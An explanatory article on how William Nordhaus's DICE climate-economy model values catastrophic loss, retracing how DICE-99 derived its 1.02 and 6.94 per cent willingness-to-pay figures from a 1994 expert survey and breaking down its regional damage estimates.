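# How the DICE climate-economy model values catastrophic loss, from DICE-99 to DICE-2023

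## What does it mean to put a price on a climate catastrophe?

DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is a small computer model of the world economy and the climate. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, presented the first version in 1990 and has revised it several times since. Governments, including that of the United States, use it to estimate how much harm each tonne of carbon dioxide does. Part of that harm is the risk that warming might cause an economic collapse as deep as the Great Depression, or deeper. Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put a price on that risk in *Warming the World* (2000), estimating that people would give up 1.02 per cent of world output each year to eliminate it at 2.5 °C of warming, and 6.94 per cent at 6 °C.

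Both figures come from DICE-99, the version of the model that the book describes. Their meaning depends on how the model works and on a few definitions. Neither is a forecast of how far output will fall, and nobody actually pays them.

### One tonne of carbon dioxide in DICE

An integrated assessment model joins the economy, emissions, the climate and the damage from warming in one set of equations. Such models grew out of the energy models of the 1970s, as Nordhaus recounts in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* (2017), and there are now dozens, the largest with as many as half a million variables. DICE is one of the smaller ones. Its 2016 version has 12 behavioural equations and can simulate a thousand years in five seconds. A model this small can compare the costs and benefits of climate policy in a single calculation, but it provides little detail on particular regions or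 industries. RICE has the same basic structure but divides the world into regions.

DICE is built on the Ramsey model, a standard theory of economic growth in which a society consumes less today and invests the difference so it can consume more later. Nordhaus added the climate as another kind of capital. Cutting emissions lowers output now but leaves later generations a less damaged economy.

*Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) sets out the DICE-2023 equations in full, and they show what happens to a single tonne of carbon dioxide. The tonne begins with output, which comes from capital, labour and technology. An earlier and longer working paper with the same title (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) gives 0.291 tonnes of industrial carbon dioxide for every $1,000 of output in 2020, so one tonne goes with about $3,400 of output.

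After the tonne enters the air, the oceans and the land gradually absorb part of it. The share absorbed falls as people's total emissions grow. In a comparison of carbon-cycle models that Barrage and Nordhaus cite, 30 per cent of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon is still in the air after a century, compared with 70 per cent of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes.

Carbon dioxide that stays in the air traps heat. Each doubling of its concentration eventually warms the earth's surface by 3.0 °C, so an extra tonne causes slightly less warming when the air already holds a lot. Some of the warming comes quickly and some slowly, because the upper ocean heats faster than the deep ocean. With the working paper's parameters, about 1.7 °C of the 3.0 °C arrives with a lag of roughly four years and the other 1.3 °C with a lag of more than two centuries, so a tonne emitted in 2020 will affect people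 for a very long time.

Warming then reduces output:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

A is the level of technology, K is capital and L is labour, and together they give the output of an economy without climate change. Λ is the fraction spent on cutting emissions, Ω is the fraction that warming destroys, and Q is what remains. People consume some of Q and invest the rest, so a loss in one year also leaves slightly less capital for the next.

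In the last step, DICE converts consumption per person into "utility", a measure in which an extra dollar counts for less the richer people are. It multiplies utility by population, gives later years a lower weight and adds up the results to get total welfare. The program then searches for the path of saving and emissions cuts that gives the highest total. Catastrophe enters this calculation only through Ω.

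### Damage as a per cent of output

The equation for Ω, the damage function, converts a rise in global temperature into a percentage loss of output. In DICE-2023 the loss grows with the square of the temperature rise and reaches 3.1 per cent at 3 °C. Because the loss is a percentage, a world twice as rich loses twice as many dollars at the same temperature. Temperature is the only input, so 3 °C of warming causes the same annual percentage loss whether it takes fifty years or two hundred, which is a weakness for anyone worried about sudden shocks.

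A loss of 1 per cent of output in DICE need not appear as a 1 per cent fall in measured gross domestic product (GDP), because DICE also counts losses that have no market price, which make up much of what people fear from warming. *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), the National Academies' review of the models that the US government used, calls physical and social effects, such as deaths or flooded land, "impacts" and their money value "damages". DICE contains only one good, so Nordhaus and Boyer work with "generalized consumption", which includes leisure, cultural amenities and the enjoyment of nature along with food and shelter. They convert each non-market loss into the income people would give up to avoid it.

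Their treatment of American national parks shows how rough the conversion can be. They put the capital value of the parks at $250 billion and assume that Americans would pay 1 per cent of that each year, $2.5 billion, to prevent the disruption from 2.5 °C of warming. They call this method speculative. Some entries are gains, such as their estimate that the same warming improves outdoor leisure in the United States by about 0.3 per cent of GDP. Once everything is in units of income, a hurricane, a lost species and a small chance of economic ruin can be added together, but readers can't tell from the total which of them dominates or how much anyone knows about it.

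### The social cost of carbon and discounting

The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does. Calculating present value involves discounting, which gives later damage less weight. DICE discounts future damage for two main reasons: people in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them, and the model gives later generations less weight because they are later. DICE-2023 also adjusts for risk, and its near-term rate is 4.5 per cent a year, declining over time. The choice of rate has a large effect over a century. At 5 per cent, $100 of damage a hundred years away is worth 76 cents today; at 1 per cent it is worth $37. Barrage and Nordhaus put the social cost of carbon for 2020 at $66 a tonne under current policies. With a constant rate of 5 per cent their figure is $32, and with 1 per cent it is $485. The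 choice of rate also explains much of the difference between models' estimates. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, which uses a different model named GIVE, has a preferred estimate of $185 at a near-term rate of 2 per cent, and DICE-2023 gives $176 at a constant 2 per cent.

The social cost of carbon also depends on the damage function. When Barrage and Nordhaus use one about three times as steep, the social cost of carbon on the welfare-maximising policy path rises from $50 to $124 a tonne. Adding catastrophic losses to the damage function therefore raises the social cost of carbon.

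### Tipping points, catastrophes and gradual damage

A tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. A catastrophic loss is a large, lasting fall in income, about 30 per cent of world output in DICE-99. Either can happen without the other, and Kopp, Shwom and colleagues (2016), in *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks*, criticize the literature for confusing them for decades.

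In ordinary speech a tipping point brings sudden change, but a climatic threshold may only commit the world to a change that then takes centuries. In an example from Kopp and colleagues, 2.8 °C of warming would commit the world to about 6.4 metres of sea-level rise, of which they expect only about 0.6 metres by 2100. If the rest took millennia, people might adapt at little cost. Kopp and colleagues would prefer to keep "tipping point" for thresholds with fast consequences and use "critical threshold" for the general case, but most writers on climate use "tipping point" for both.

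Even a faster change need not ruin the world economy. Kopp and colleagues report a study by Link and Tol of a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northwards. In that study, the collapse lowered world GDP in 2100 by only about 0.1 per cent, with losses of up to about 4 per cent in a few countries. One study with one model is not enough to settle how harmful such a collapse would be, but it shows that a large physical change does not by itself establish a large economic loss.

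A catastrophic loss need not involve a climatic threshold. Mass migration or civil conflict might become self-reinforcing, or gradual warming might do enough harm to set off a crisis. The size of the loss is also unclear. DICE-99 drew on an earlier survey in which Nordhaus asked experts about a 25 per cent loss of global income, "approximately the loss in output during the Great Depression". Kopp and colleagues found that output in the United States and Canada fell by 29 per cent between 1929 and 1933, but that across the 67 countries with figures the fall was 10 per cent by 1932. Measured against the growth trend of the 1920s, the shortfall was 27 per cent, so the experts may have had losses of different sizes in mind.

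Gradual damage can be severe without a threshold or a collapse. In DICE-99, 2.5 °C of warming costs the low-income countries of sub-Saharan Africa 3.91 per cent of their output. Climate-related disease accounts for 3.00 percentage points of that loss and the risk of catastrophe for 0.39.

Nordhaus and Boyer themselves conflated these ideas. Their examples of possible catastrophes are physical: a sharp rise in sea level, shifting monsoons, a runaway greenhouse effect, the collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, and a change in ocean currents. The loss they priced is economic, and they did not work out how any of these events would cut world income by 30 per cent. The figure might still be about right, but without that link, better knowledge of ice sheets or monsoons cannot correct it directly.

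### The price of a small chance of a large loss

Suppose a household has an income of $50,000 and faces a 1 per cent chance of losing 20 per cent of it. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, which is 0.2 per cent of income, or $100. A household indifferent to risk would pay up to $100 to eliminate the danger.

Most people would pay more than the expected loss to remove this risk, because a dollar matters more to people who have fewer of them. Willingness to pay is the share of income they would give up for certain to remove a risk, and Nordhaus and Boyer put it at 0.32 per cent, or $160, for this gamble. The household pays the $160 out of a normal year's income by giving up whatever it will miss least, whereas each dollar of the $10,000 loss would hurt more than the one before.

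How much more than the expected loss a household would pay to avoid the risk depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly people dislike proportional gambles with income. Nordhaus and Boyer assume a value of 4. At that value, if income falls from $50,000 to $40,000, the last dollar lost matters about 2.4 times as much as the first. Averaged over the whole $10,000, a lost dollar matters about 1.6 times as much, so the household would pay about 1.6 times its expected loss of 0.2 per cent, or 0.32 per cent of its income. The gap widens quickly for larger losses. If the household stood to lose 40 per cent, the expected loss would double to 0.4 per cent, while willingness to pay would nearly quadruple, to about 1.2 per cent.

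The price depends heavily on the value of 4. DICE-99 uses a value of 1 when it compares the consumption of richer and poorer generations, and with that value the household would pay only about 0.22 per cent to escape the original gamble. Barrage and Nordhaus insist that the two numbers measure different things, one the trade-off between generations and the other the dislike of risk. Their position is reasonable, but it means that the rest of the model provides no check on the value of 4, which turns a modest expected loss into a much larger price.

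Nordhaus and Boyer compare willingness to pay to an "insurance premium", which helps to explain how DICE-99 represents catastrophic risk. The standard model is deterministic, as are nearly all the versions that Nordhaus (2018) reviews in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*. It follows a single path with no random events, so no catastrophe ever occurs in it. Instead, a world at 2.5 °C has 1.02 per cent less output every year to account for the risk. In reality, that world would either escape the catastrophe and lose nothing to it or suffer it and lose around 30 per cent. Unlike an ordinary insurance premium, the deduction does not entitle anyone to a payout.

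### The versions of DICE

The number after the name is the version year, and publication often came later. The revisions have been large. By Nordhaus's reckoning, the social cost of carbon for 2015 is about $5 a tonne in the first published version and $31 in the 2016 one. The main versions are:

- **DICE-1992**, which Nordhaus first presented in 1990 and described in full in a book of 1994.
- **DICE-99**, published in 2000 together with its regional counterpart, RICE-99.
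- **DICE-2007**, published in a book of 2008.
- **DICE-2010**, released alongside RICE-2010.
- **DICE-2013R**, with a manual by Nordhaus and Paul Sztorc dated October 2013.
- **DICE-2016R**, published in 2017 and 2018 after a further revision, DICE-2016R2.
- **DICE-2023**, a working paper in April 2023 and a journal article in March 2024.

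## How did DICE-99 arrive at 1.02 and 6.94 per cent of output?

The two figures start from a survey of 19 people's opinions that Nordhaus published in 1994. Nordhaus and Boyer took two probabilities of catastrophe from it, doubled them, increased the loss by a fifth and spread it unevenly over 13 regions. They then worked out what people who dislike risk would pay to avoid the loss, and adjusted the answer for the incomes they expected in 2100. All the steps after the survey were judgement or arithmetic. Their book gives enough intermediate numbers to retrace most of the arithmetic, but readers have to guess one step.

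### The 1994 survey

Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, described in-depth interviews with social and natural scientists about the economic effects of warming. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, count ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers among the 19 participants, who included Nordhaus himself. Eight of the economists worked mainly outside environmental economics. Only three of the natural scientists specialized in climate or weather, among them Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University.

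Keen and colleagues, who want governments to stop using DICE to judge climate risk, object that these people were not experts in the way that respondents to later surveys on tipping points were. The objection is fair for some of them. Lawrence Summers's main qualification was having supervised a report on development and the environment as chief economist of the World Bank. But it is hard to say who would have been an expert on this question. A climatologist may know how likely the monsoon is to shift but not what that would do to world income, and an economist has the opposite problem.

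The interviews covered three scenarios: 3 °C of warming by 2090 (A), 6 °C by 2175 (B) and 6 °C by 2090 (C). For each scenario, 18 of the 19 respondents gave a best guess, a low estimate and a high estimate of the damage as a share of world output. The other, a climate scientist, refused, arguing that nobody could work out an economic loss from one global average temperature.

In a separate question about catastrophe, Nordhaus asked how likely each scenario was to cause a 25 per cent loss of world income that continued "indefinitely". He compared the size of the loss to that of the Great Depression, which ended, so respondents may have disagreed about how long the loss would last as well as how large it would be. The question also did not specify a cause, so the answers may cover anything from a collapsing ice sheet to a war over water.

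The table shows the damage estimates, as Keen and colleagues summarize them, alongside the probabilities of catastrophe in Nordhaus and Boyer, all as percentages.

| Scenario | Median damage | Mean damage | Highest best guess | Probability of catastrophe, mean | Probability of catastrophe, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 °C by 2090 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 21 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B: 6 °C by 2175 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 35 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
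| C: 6 °C by 2090 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 62 | no figure | no figure |

Most of the best guesses were small, but the respondents were more worried than those guesses suggest. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, examined the individual answers for scenarios A and C and found that in 27 of the 36 cases the high estimate lay further from the best guess than the low estimate did. Even many of the optimists therefore thought a bad surprise more likely than a good one. When Roughgarden and Schneider pooled all the answers, they found a chance of more than 10 per cent that 3 °C of warming would cost more than 10 per cent of world output.

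### Two different means

The calculation depends most on the mean of 0.6 per cent for scenario A, which is in some doubt. Gjerde, Grepperud and Kverndokk (1998), in *Optimal Climate Policy under the Possibility of a Catastrophe*, used the same survey to set up a different climate-economy model and put that mean at 4.8 per cent, eight times as high.

Both numbers may be right, if the 0.6 per cent is a trimmed mean. According to Roughgarden and Schneider, Nordhaus's own uncertainty analysis of DICE used a "trimmed mean" of the survey, which leaves out the three highest and three lowest answers. They were writing about the damage estimates, and Nordhaus and Boyer call their 0.6 per cent simply a mean, so it is a guess that the same trimming produced it. If 18 people answered the catastrophe question and their mean was 4.8 per cent, their probabilities add up to about 86 percentage points. The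 middle twelve, with a mean of 0.6 per cent, account for only 7 of those points, and the three lowest for at most 2. The three highest answers must then have averaged about 26 per cent.

Trimming normally protects an average from extreme answers at either end, but here nearly all the answers are close to zero, so none can be extremely low. Dropping the three lowest changes almost nothing, while dropping the three highest removes about nine-tenths of the total. Trimming is still defensible, because three people who put the chance of a permanent depression at one in four may be wrong, and one extreme answer can dominate the average of a small sample. But the estimated cost of a rare disaster depends on the high answers that trimming removes.

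The answers also varied by discipline. Roughgarden and Schneider say that all the natural scientists who took part were among the pessimistic outliers on damage. Schneider was one of those scientists and so had a stake in the claim, but the averages they give for each discipline support it. The natural scientists' best guesses of the damage from 3 °C of warming averaged about 13 per cent of world output, the environmental economists' about 7 per cent, and those of the remaining social scientists, mostly mainstream economists, under 2 per cent.

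The split was probably even wider for catastrophe. Nordhaus wrote, in a passage quoted by Keen and colleagues, that the eight economists from other fields saw much less potential for a calamity, "about one-30th of the magnitude estimated by the natural scientists". The factor of 30 probably refers to the chance of a calamity, because the passage is about calamity and the averages above differ only seven- or eightfold. Keen and colleagues instead take it to mean that the scientists expected 30 times as much damage.

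Some specialists in expert judgement advise against averaging the answers of groups that see a problem so differently, and would report each group's estimate separately. Roughgarden and Schneider mention this advice but mostly ignore it, because a separate estimate for the natural scientists would rest on a handful of people. The small sample makes either choice questionable. The survey did not yield a single agreed probability, and 0.6 per cent is close to the view of the typical respondent, who was an economist.

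### Doubling the risk and enlarging the loss

By the time they wrote their book, Nordhaus and Boyer thought the survey understated the danger. Their main reason was new research on the Atlantic overturning circulation. The geochemist Wallace Broecker had argued that past jumps in this circulation came with large, abrupt, global climate changes. In model runs by Thomas Stocker and Andreas Schmittner, warming of 4 °C within one century shut the circulation down for at least a thousand years. When the same warming took two centuries, the circulation weakened and later recovered.

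From this Nordhaus and Boyer concluded that the risk of major harm rises sharply beyond 2 or 3 °C. They therefore doubled the survey's probability for 6 °C from 3.4 to 6.8 per cent. They also doubled its probability for 3 °C from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent and applied the result to 2.5 °C, so the increase at that lower temperature is somewhat more than a doubling. For the same reason, they raised the loss from 25 to 30 per cent of world income.

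The evidence they cite justifies the direction of these changes but not their size. Neither Broecker's argument nor the model runs give a reason to choose a factor of two over one and a half or five. Some evidence of the time was also less alarming. Gjerde and colleagues cite an estimate that the West Antarctic Ice Sheet had only about a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a rapid rise in sea level over the next century or two.

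Stocker and Schmittner's result also depended on how fast the world warms, which DICE leaves out of its damage function. Nordhaus and Boyer needed one probability for 6 °C, and the survey had asked about two scenarios with that much warming. They used the slower one, B, which fits their own projections. Without any climate policy, RICE-99 reaches slightly less than 2.5 °C around 2100, so the faster scenario, 6 °C by 2090, is far outside its range. But the respondents expected faster warming to do more damage, with a mean estimate for 6 °C of 6.1 per cent in the slow scenario and 10.4 per cent in the fast one.

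DICE-99 uses the 1.2 per cent as the chance that a world at 2.5 °C is living with the loss. The figure is easy to misread as the chance of a catastrophe in each year, but an annual risk of that size would add up to about a 70 per cent chance over a century. In the survey, too, the probability applies to a whole scenario.

### Which regions lose most

Nordhaus and Boyer did not assume that a catastrophe would hit everyone equally. They gave each of their 13 regions a vulnerability of 1, 1.5 or 2, and chose the basic loss so that the world as a whole would lose 30 per cent. That produced losses of 22.1, 33.2 and 44.2 per cent. (Their table labels these "expected loss", by which they mean the loss if the catastrophe happens, before multiplying by its probability.)

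Western Europe and India have the highest vulnerability. Europe's rating fits the concern about ocean currents, and India's probably reflects its dependence on the monsoon, though Nordhaus and Boyer do not give reasons for individual regions. Some other ratings are hard to explain. Africa has the lowest vulnerability, the same as the United States and Japan, even though it suffers more than almost any other region from gradual warming in the same model.

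### The price for each region

The last ingredient is relative risk aversion, which Nordhaus and Boyer set at 4. They print the inputs and the results but no equation. One simple formula reproduces their results:

WTP = p × [(1 − L)^−3 − 1] / 3

Here WTP is willingness to pay as a share of income, p is the probability of the catastrophe and L is the share of income that people lose if it happens. For the United States at 2.5 °C, p is 0.012 and L is 0.221. So 1 − L is 0.779, and raising that to the power of −3 gives 2.115. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives 0.372, and multiplying by p gives 0.0045, or 0.45 per cent of income, which matches their table.

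The formula is inferred from the table, but the evidence for it is good. It matches all the regional prices at both temperatures to within about 0.01 of a percentage point. It also matches the book's two worked examples, a 1 per cent chance of losing 20 per cent of income and a 1 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent.

The formula comes from the standard model of constant risk aversion. With risk aversion of 4, the worth of an extra dollar is proportional to income to the power of −4, so a person at half of normal income values it 16 times as much as at normal income. Adding up the worth of every dollar lost, from normal income down to a fraction 1 − L of it, gives [(1 − L)^−3 − 1] / 3. Multiplying by p gives the average harm from the risk, measured in dollars of a normal year.

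That last phrase hides an approximation. Each further dollar that people pay to remove a risk hurts more too, but the formula treats them all as equally painless, so it overstates what people would pay. The exact payment w solves this equation instead:

(1 − w)^−3 = (1 − p) + p × (1 − L)^−3

The left side measures how well off someone is after paying w for certain, and the right side measures how well off someone who keeps the gamble is on average. The book's second example shows which method was used, because the exact answer would be 1.18 per cent and the printed figure is 1.21.

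| Vulnerability | Regions | Loss in a catastrophe (%) | Price at 2.5 °C, book (%) | Price at 2.5 °C, exact (%) | Price at 6 °C, book (%) | Price at 6 °C, exact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, China, Japan, high-income OPEC, Eastern Europe, middle income, Africa | 22.1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 2.53 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | Russia, other high income, lower middle income, low income | 33.2 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 5.33 | 4.8 |
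| 2 | Western Europe, India | 44.2 | 1.90 | 1.83 | 10.79 | 8.9 |

At 2.5 °C the error is too small to matter, because the payments are small. At 6 °C it reaches almost two percentage points for Western Europe and India. At high enough probabilities the formula gives impossible results. It implies that Europeans would pay 158 per cent of their income to avoid a 44 per cent loss that was certain to happen. For the world as a whole, the exact method would probably lower the 6.94 per cent to between 6.0 and 6.3 per cent.

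Doubling the loss from 22.1 to 44.2 per cent more than quadruples the price. The vulnerability ratings therefore matter more than they appear to, and a catastrophe that hits regions unevenly costs more in DICE-99 than an even one of the same total size. The method implicitly assumes that regions don't help each other. If Americans sent money to a ruined Europe, the worst losses would be smaller and so would the price.

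Nordhaus and Boyer also write that willingness to pay ranges from 0.45 to 1.9 per cent of income at 2.5 °C, and from 2.5 to 10.8 per cent at 6 °C. These ranges are the differences between regions in the table and don't measure how uncertain any of the figures are.

### Incomes in 2100

Before combining the regions, the authors raised the prices to allow for economic growth. They assumed that the share of income people would pay rises by about 0.1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in income (an income elasticity of 0.1). Someone with twice the income would pay a share about 7 per cent larger, and someone with ten times the income a share about 26 per cent larger.

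They attribute this to richer people being more averse to catastrophe, but cite no evidence. This also fits poorly with the rest of the method, because constant relative risk aversion implies that rich and poor people facing the same proportional gamble would give up the same share of income to avoid it. The elasticity is therefore an extra assumption on top of the value of 4.

The adjustment adds up over a century of growth. At 6 °C, US willingness to pay to avoid catastrophe rises from 2.53 per cent in the regional table to 2.97 per cent in the book's summary of all damage, and India's rises from 10.79 to 15.41 per cent. If the elasticity is the only cause, the increases imply incomes about five times higher in the United States and about 35 times higher in India. The percentage therefore rises more in poorer countries, where incomes grow faster.

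The figures for 2.5 °C follow a different pattern, and explaining them requires guesswork. The American price falls slightly, from 0.45 per cent in the regional table to 0.44 per cent in the summary table. Nordhaus and Boyer attribute the differences between the tables to the use of 2100 incomes, but that cannot explain a fall, because Americans in 2100 should be richer and so willing to pay a larger share. In the regional table, every price at 6 °C is about 5.7 times the price at 2.5 °C, because 6.8 per cent is about 5.7 times 1.2 per cent, but in the summary table it is about 6.8 times in all 13 regions.

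The second ratio is 1.2 times the first, and 3 °C is 1.2 times 2.5 °C. Elsewhere in the chapter, Nordhaus and Boyer say that they treat catastrophic damage as rising in a straight line up to 3 °C. The simplest explanation is that they calculated the figure for 3 °C, the temperature in the survey, and reduced it by a sixth for 2.5 °C, though they do not say so. If this is right, their stated inputs, which include a 1.2 per cent chance of catastrophe at 2.5 °C, imply a world figure of about 1.22 per cent rather than 1.02 per cent.

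In DICE-99, the damage above 3 °C follows a power of temperature. On the same reading, the price rises 5.7-fold between 3 and 6 °C, which requires a power of about 2.5. The 5.7 is the ratio of two survey figures, 3.4 and 0.6 per cent. The survey's medians, 2.0 and 0.5 per cent, would give a ratio of 4 and a power of 2. The final RICE-99 equation for each region is a quadratic curve through only the totals at 2.5 and 6 °C.

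### From thirteen regions to one number

To get a world figure, Nordhaus and Boyer averaged the regional prices, weighting each region by its projected output in 2100. The fast-growing poorer regions, including India, which has the highest price, therefore count for more than they would if weighted by 1990s output.

Weighting by output counts every dollar of loss equally, wherever it occurs. The authors also tried weighting by 1995 population, which counts each person's percentage loss equally. For catastrophe, the two methods give similar world figures: 1.02 per cent with output weights and 1.05 per cent with population weights at 2.5 °C, and 6.94 and 7.12 per cent at 6 °C. The choice matters much more for disease, where the world figure rises from 0.10 per cent to 0.56 per cent with population weights, because the harm falls mainly on poor countries with many people and little output.

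### How much each choice adds

The following table starts from the survey and adds one step at a time. All figures are percentages of world output.

| Step | 2.5 °C | 6 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the survey's mean probability by a 25 per cent loss | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Double the probability | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| Raise the loss to 30 per cent | 0.36 | 2.04 |
| Add relative risk aversion of 4, with the same loss everywhere | 0.77 | 4.34 |
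| Let the loss differ between regions | 0.8 to 1.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Use the incomes and outputs of 2100 | 1.22 | 6.94 |
| Scale the lower figure down from 3 °C | 1.02 | 6.94 |

The fifth row is a range because the book does not give each region's weight. The range covers every set of weights that makes the average loss 30 per cent. The last two rows for 2.5 °C depend on the explanation above for the odd ratio between the tables.

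Risk aversion and the doubling of the probability each roughly double the price. Raising the loss from 25 to 30 per cent directly adds only a fifth, but a larger loss also increases the effect of risk aversion. With a loss of 30 per cent everywhere, the price at 2.5 °C would be 0.43 per cent of output with a risk aversion of 1 and 1.19 per cent with a value of 6, instead of 0.77 per cent, though all three estimates are defensible.

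Keen and colleagues retell Nordhaus and Boyer's calculation with the survey's original probabilities of 0.6 and 3.4 per cent and leave out the doubling, so anyone who follows their account will get only about half the published figures. They also describe the catastrophe as a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. The possibility of such a collapse was Nordhaus and Boyer's reason for raising the probabilities, but the event they priced was a loss of income from any cause. Keen and colleagues are right that the price is proportional to the probability, so a higher probability would raise it a great deal.

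The exact shape of the catastrophe makes less difference. *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change* (Yohe, 1996) uses a high-damage case that Nordhaus and the economist Alan Manne had specified for a comparison of climate-economy models. That case also drew on expert surveys, but it had a smaller loss, 12.48 per cent of world output at 3 °C, and a higher probability, 5 per cent. The formula above gives that gamble a price of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent of output, depending on whether the 1.6 per cent of ordinary damage included in the case is subtracted. The DICE-99 catastrophe, with the same loss everywhere, has a price of 0.77 per cent. The agreement is mild reassurance at best, because Nordhaus chose the inputs for both.

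The choice of average matters more than all of these steps. With the mean of 4.8 per cent that Gjerde and colleagues report for scenario A, the first row of the table would be 1.2 per cent, which is above the published 1.02 before any doubling, larger loss or allowance for risk aversion. Applying the later steps too would give about 8 per cent of world output with Nordhaus and Boyer's formula, or about 7 per cent with the exact method. That is roughly the 6.94 per cent they published for a world at 6 °C.

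## How much of DICE-99's total damage is catastrophe?

In the regional estimates that Nordhaus and Boyer prepared for RICE-99, catastrophe accounts for 68 per cent of the damage from 2.5 °C of warming (1.02 of 1.50 per cent of world output). The share for DICE-99 itself needs further calculation, because that model has a single equation for all damage, with no separate term for catastrophe, and gives a lower total at 2.5 °C.

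### The other six categories

Nordhaus and Boyer divide damage into seven categories. The table shows the world average for each at 2.5 °C of warming as a percentage of output, with gains as negative numbers. The first column weights the regions by projected output in 2100 and the second by population in 1995.

| Category | Output weights | Population weights | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1.02 | 1.05 | The 1994 survey, with adjustments |
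| Coasts | 0.32 | 0.12 | A US figure, scaled by land near the sea |
| Settlements and ecosystems | 0.17 | 0.10 | An assumed capital value |
| Agriculture | 0.13 | 0.17 | Studies of crops and land use |
| Health | 0.10 | 0.56 | Years of life lost to climate-related disease |
| Other markets | 0.05 | 0.23 | Assumed changes in energy spending |
| Leisure | −0.29 | −0.03 | American time-use diaries |
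| Total as published | 1.50 | 1.88 | |

The other damage figures are rough too. For agriculture, Nordhaus and Boyer relied mostly on a study by the US Department of Agriculture. They chose the second-worst of its four climate scenarios to allow for people's dislike of losses, and the study left out the benefit of extra carbon dioxide to crops, so the damage estimate is probably too high. For coasts, they put the American loss at 0.1 per cent of income, largely to allow for worse storms, and scaled it by the share of each region's land within 10 kilometres of the sea. For health, they valued each year of life lost at two years of average income. For other markets, they assumed that warming cuts energy spending by 5 per cent in cold regions and raises it by about 8 per cent in hot ones.

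In DICE-99, catastrophe costs about twice as much as the other six categories of damage combined, but only because a gain in leisure reduces their total to 0.48 per cent of output. Without that gain, the other five cost 0.77 per cent, and catastrophe is 57 per cent of all losses. Nordhaus estimated the leisure gain from diaries that Americans kept in 1981 and extended it to the rest of the world using regional temperatures.

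The share is also high because the estimate of gradual damage is low. *The Economic Impact of Climate Change* (Tol 2008) reviews 14 estimates of the total effect of warming. Those for 2.5 °C average a loss of 0.7 per cent of world output, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate is one of them, and its loss is above the average if catastrophe is included and below it if not.

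Tol also points out that all of these studies measure what people would pay to avoid a harm. Measuring what compensation they would accept for it can give values up to ten times as high, apparently because people resent risks that others impose on them. A climate catastrophe is such a risk for most of the world, so the choice of measure may matter more for the 1.02 per cent for catastrophe than for, say, the cost of air conditioning.

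### Thirteen regions

The results vary widely by region. The next table splits each region's total damage at 2.5 °C into gradual losses, gradual gains and catastrophe, as percentages of output. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Region | Gradual losses | Gradual gains | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.66 | 0 | 2.27 | 4.93 |
| Africa | 3.51 | 0 | 0.39 | 3.91 |
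| OECD Europe | 1.36 | 0.43 | 1.91 | 2.83 |
| Low income | 1.55 | 0 | 1.09 | 2.64 |
| Middle income | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 2.44 |
| High-income OPEC | 1.49 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.95 |
| Lower middle income | 0.84 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 1.81 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Japan | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| United States | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| China | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Other high income | 0.28 | 1.61 | 0.94 | −0.39 |
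| Russia | 0.16 | 1.81 | 0.99 | −0.65 |

In the United States, gradual losses and gains almost cancel out, so catastrophe makes up nearly all of the total damage. Nordhaus and Boyer put it at $25 billion a year out of $28 billion, though the separate entries add up to only about $25 billion, so the printed total is probably a little too high. Two earlier studies, by the economists Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol, put American damage at $70 billion and $74 billion without counting catastrophe. Adding Nordhaus and Boyer's $25 billion to Fankhauser's figure would make catastrophe about a quarter of the American total.

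Catastrophe makes up two-thirds of total damage in OECD Europe. Most of that catastrophic damage comes from the region's vulnerability rating, which is twice the American one. If Nordhaus and Boyer had given Europe the American rating, its total damage would have been roughly half as large. This judgement matters a great deal for the world result because Europe bears about half of the present value of all damage in RICE-99, $1.9 trillion out of $3.9 trillion.

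India has the same high rating, but catastrophe is only 46 per cent of its total because it also loses heavily from gradual warming. Damage to farming costs it 1.08 per cent of output and disease costs it 0.69 per cent. In Africa catastrophe is just 10 per cent of the total, and disease is 77 per cent. Three methods of estimating Africa's health loss gave 2.5, 2.5 and 8.8 per cent of output. Nordhaus and Boyer reduced the average of 4.6 to 3.0 per cent because they expected public health to improve, which the third method did not account for.

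Catastrophe's share of total damage is not a meaningful figure for China, because gradual warming alone brings the country a net gain of 0.30 per cent of output, mainly through better harvests and more pleasant weather. Adding catastrophe turns that gain into a loss of 0.22 per cent. In Russia and in the group that includes Canada and Australia, the gains from gradual warming are larger than the losses from catastrophe. On these estimates, an American or Chinese government that considered only its own country's losses would have almost no reason to cut emissions apart from the risk of catastrophe.

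### Counting dollars or counting people

Catastrophe costs about the same with either set of weights, because one of the two most vulnerable regions is rich and the other is populous. The remaining categories change a lot, because disease and cooling costs fall on poor, hot countries with many people, while coastal losses and leisure gains occur mostly in rich countries with fewer people.

Catastrophe is therefore a smaller part of the population-weighted total, but the published total of 1.88 per cent is probably wrong. The seven figures in that column add up to 2.20 per cent, and weighting the 13 regional totals by 1995 population gives the same result. Catastrophe is 56 per cent of the published total and 48 per cent of the corrected one. If each person's percentage loss counts equally, about half of the damage is catastrophe, rather than two-thirds.

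### From the regional estimates to one equation

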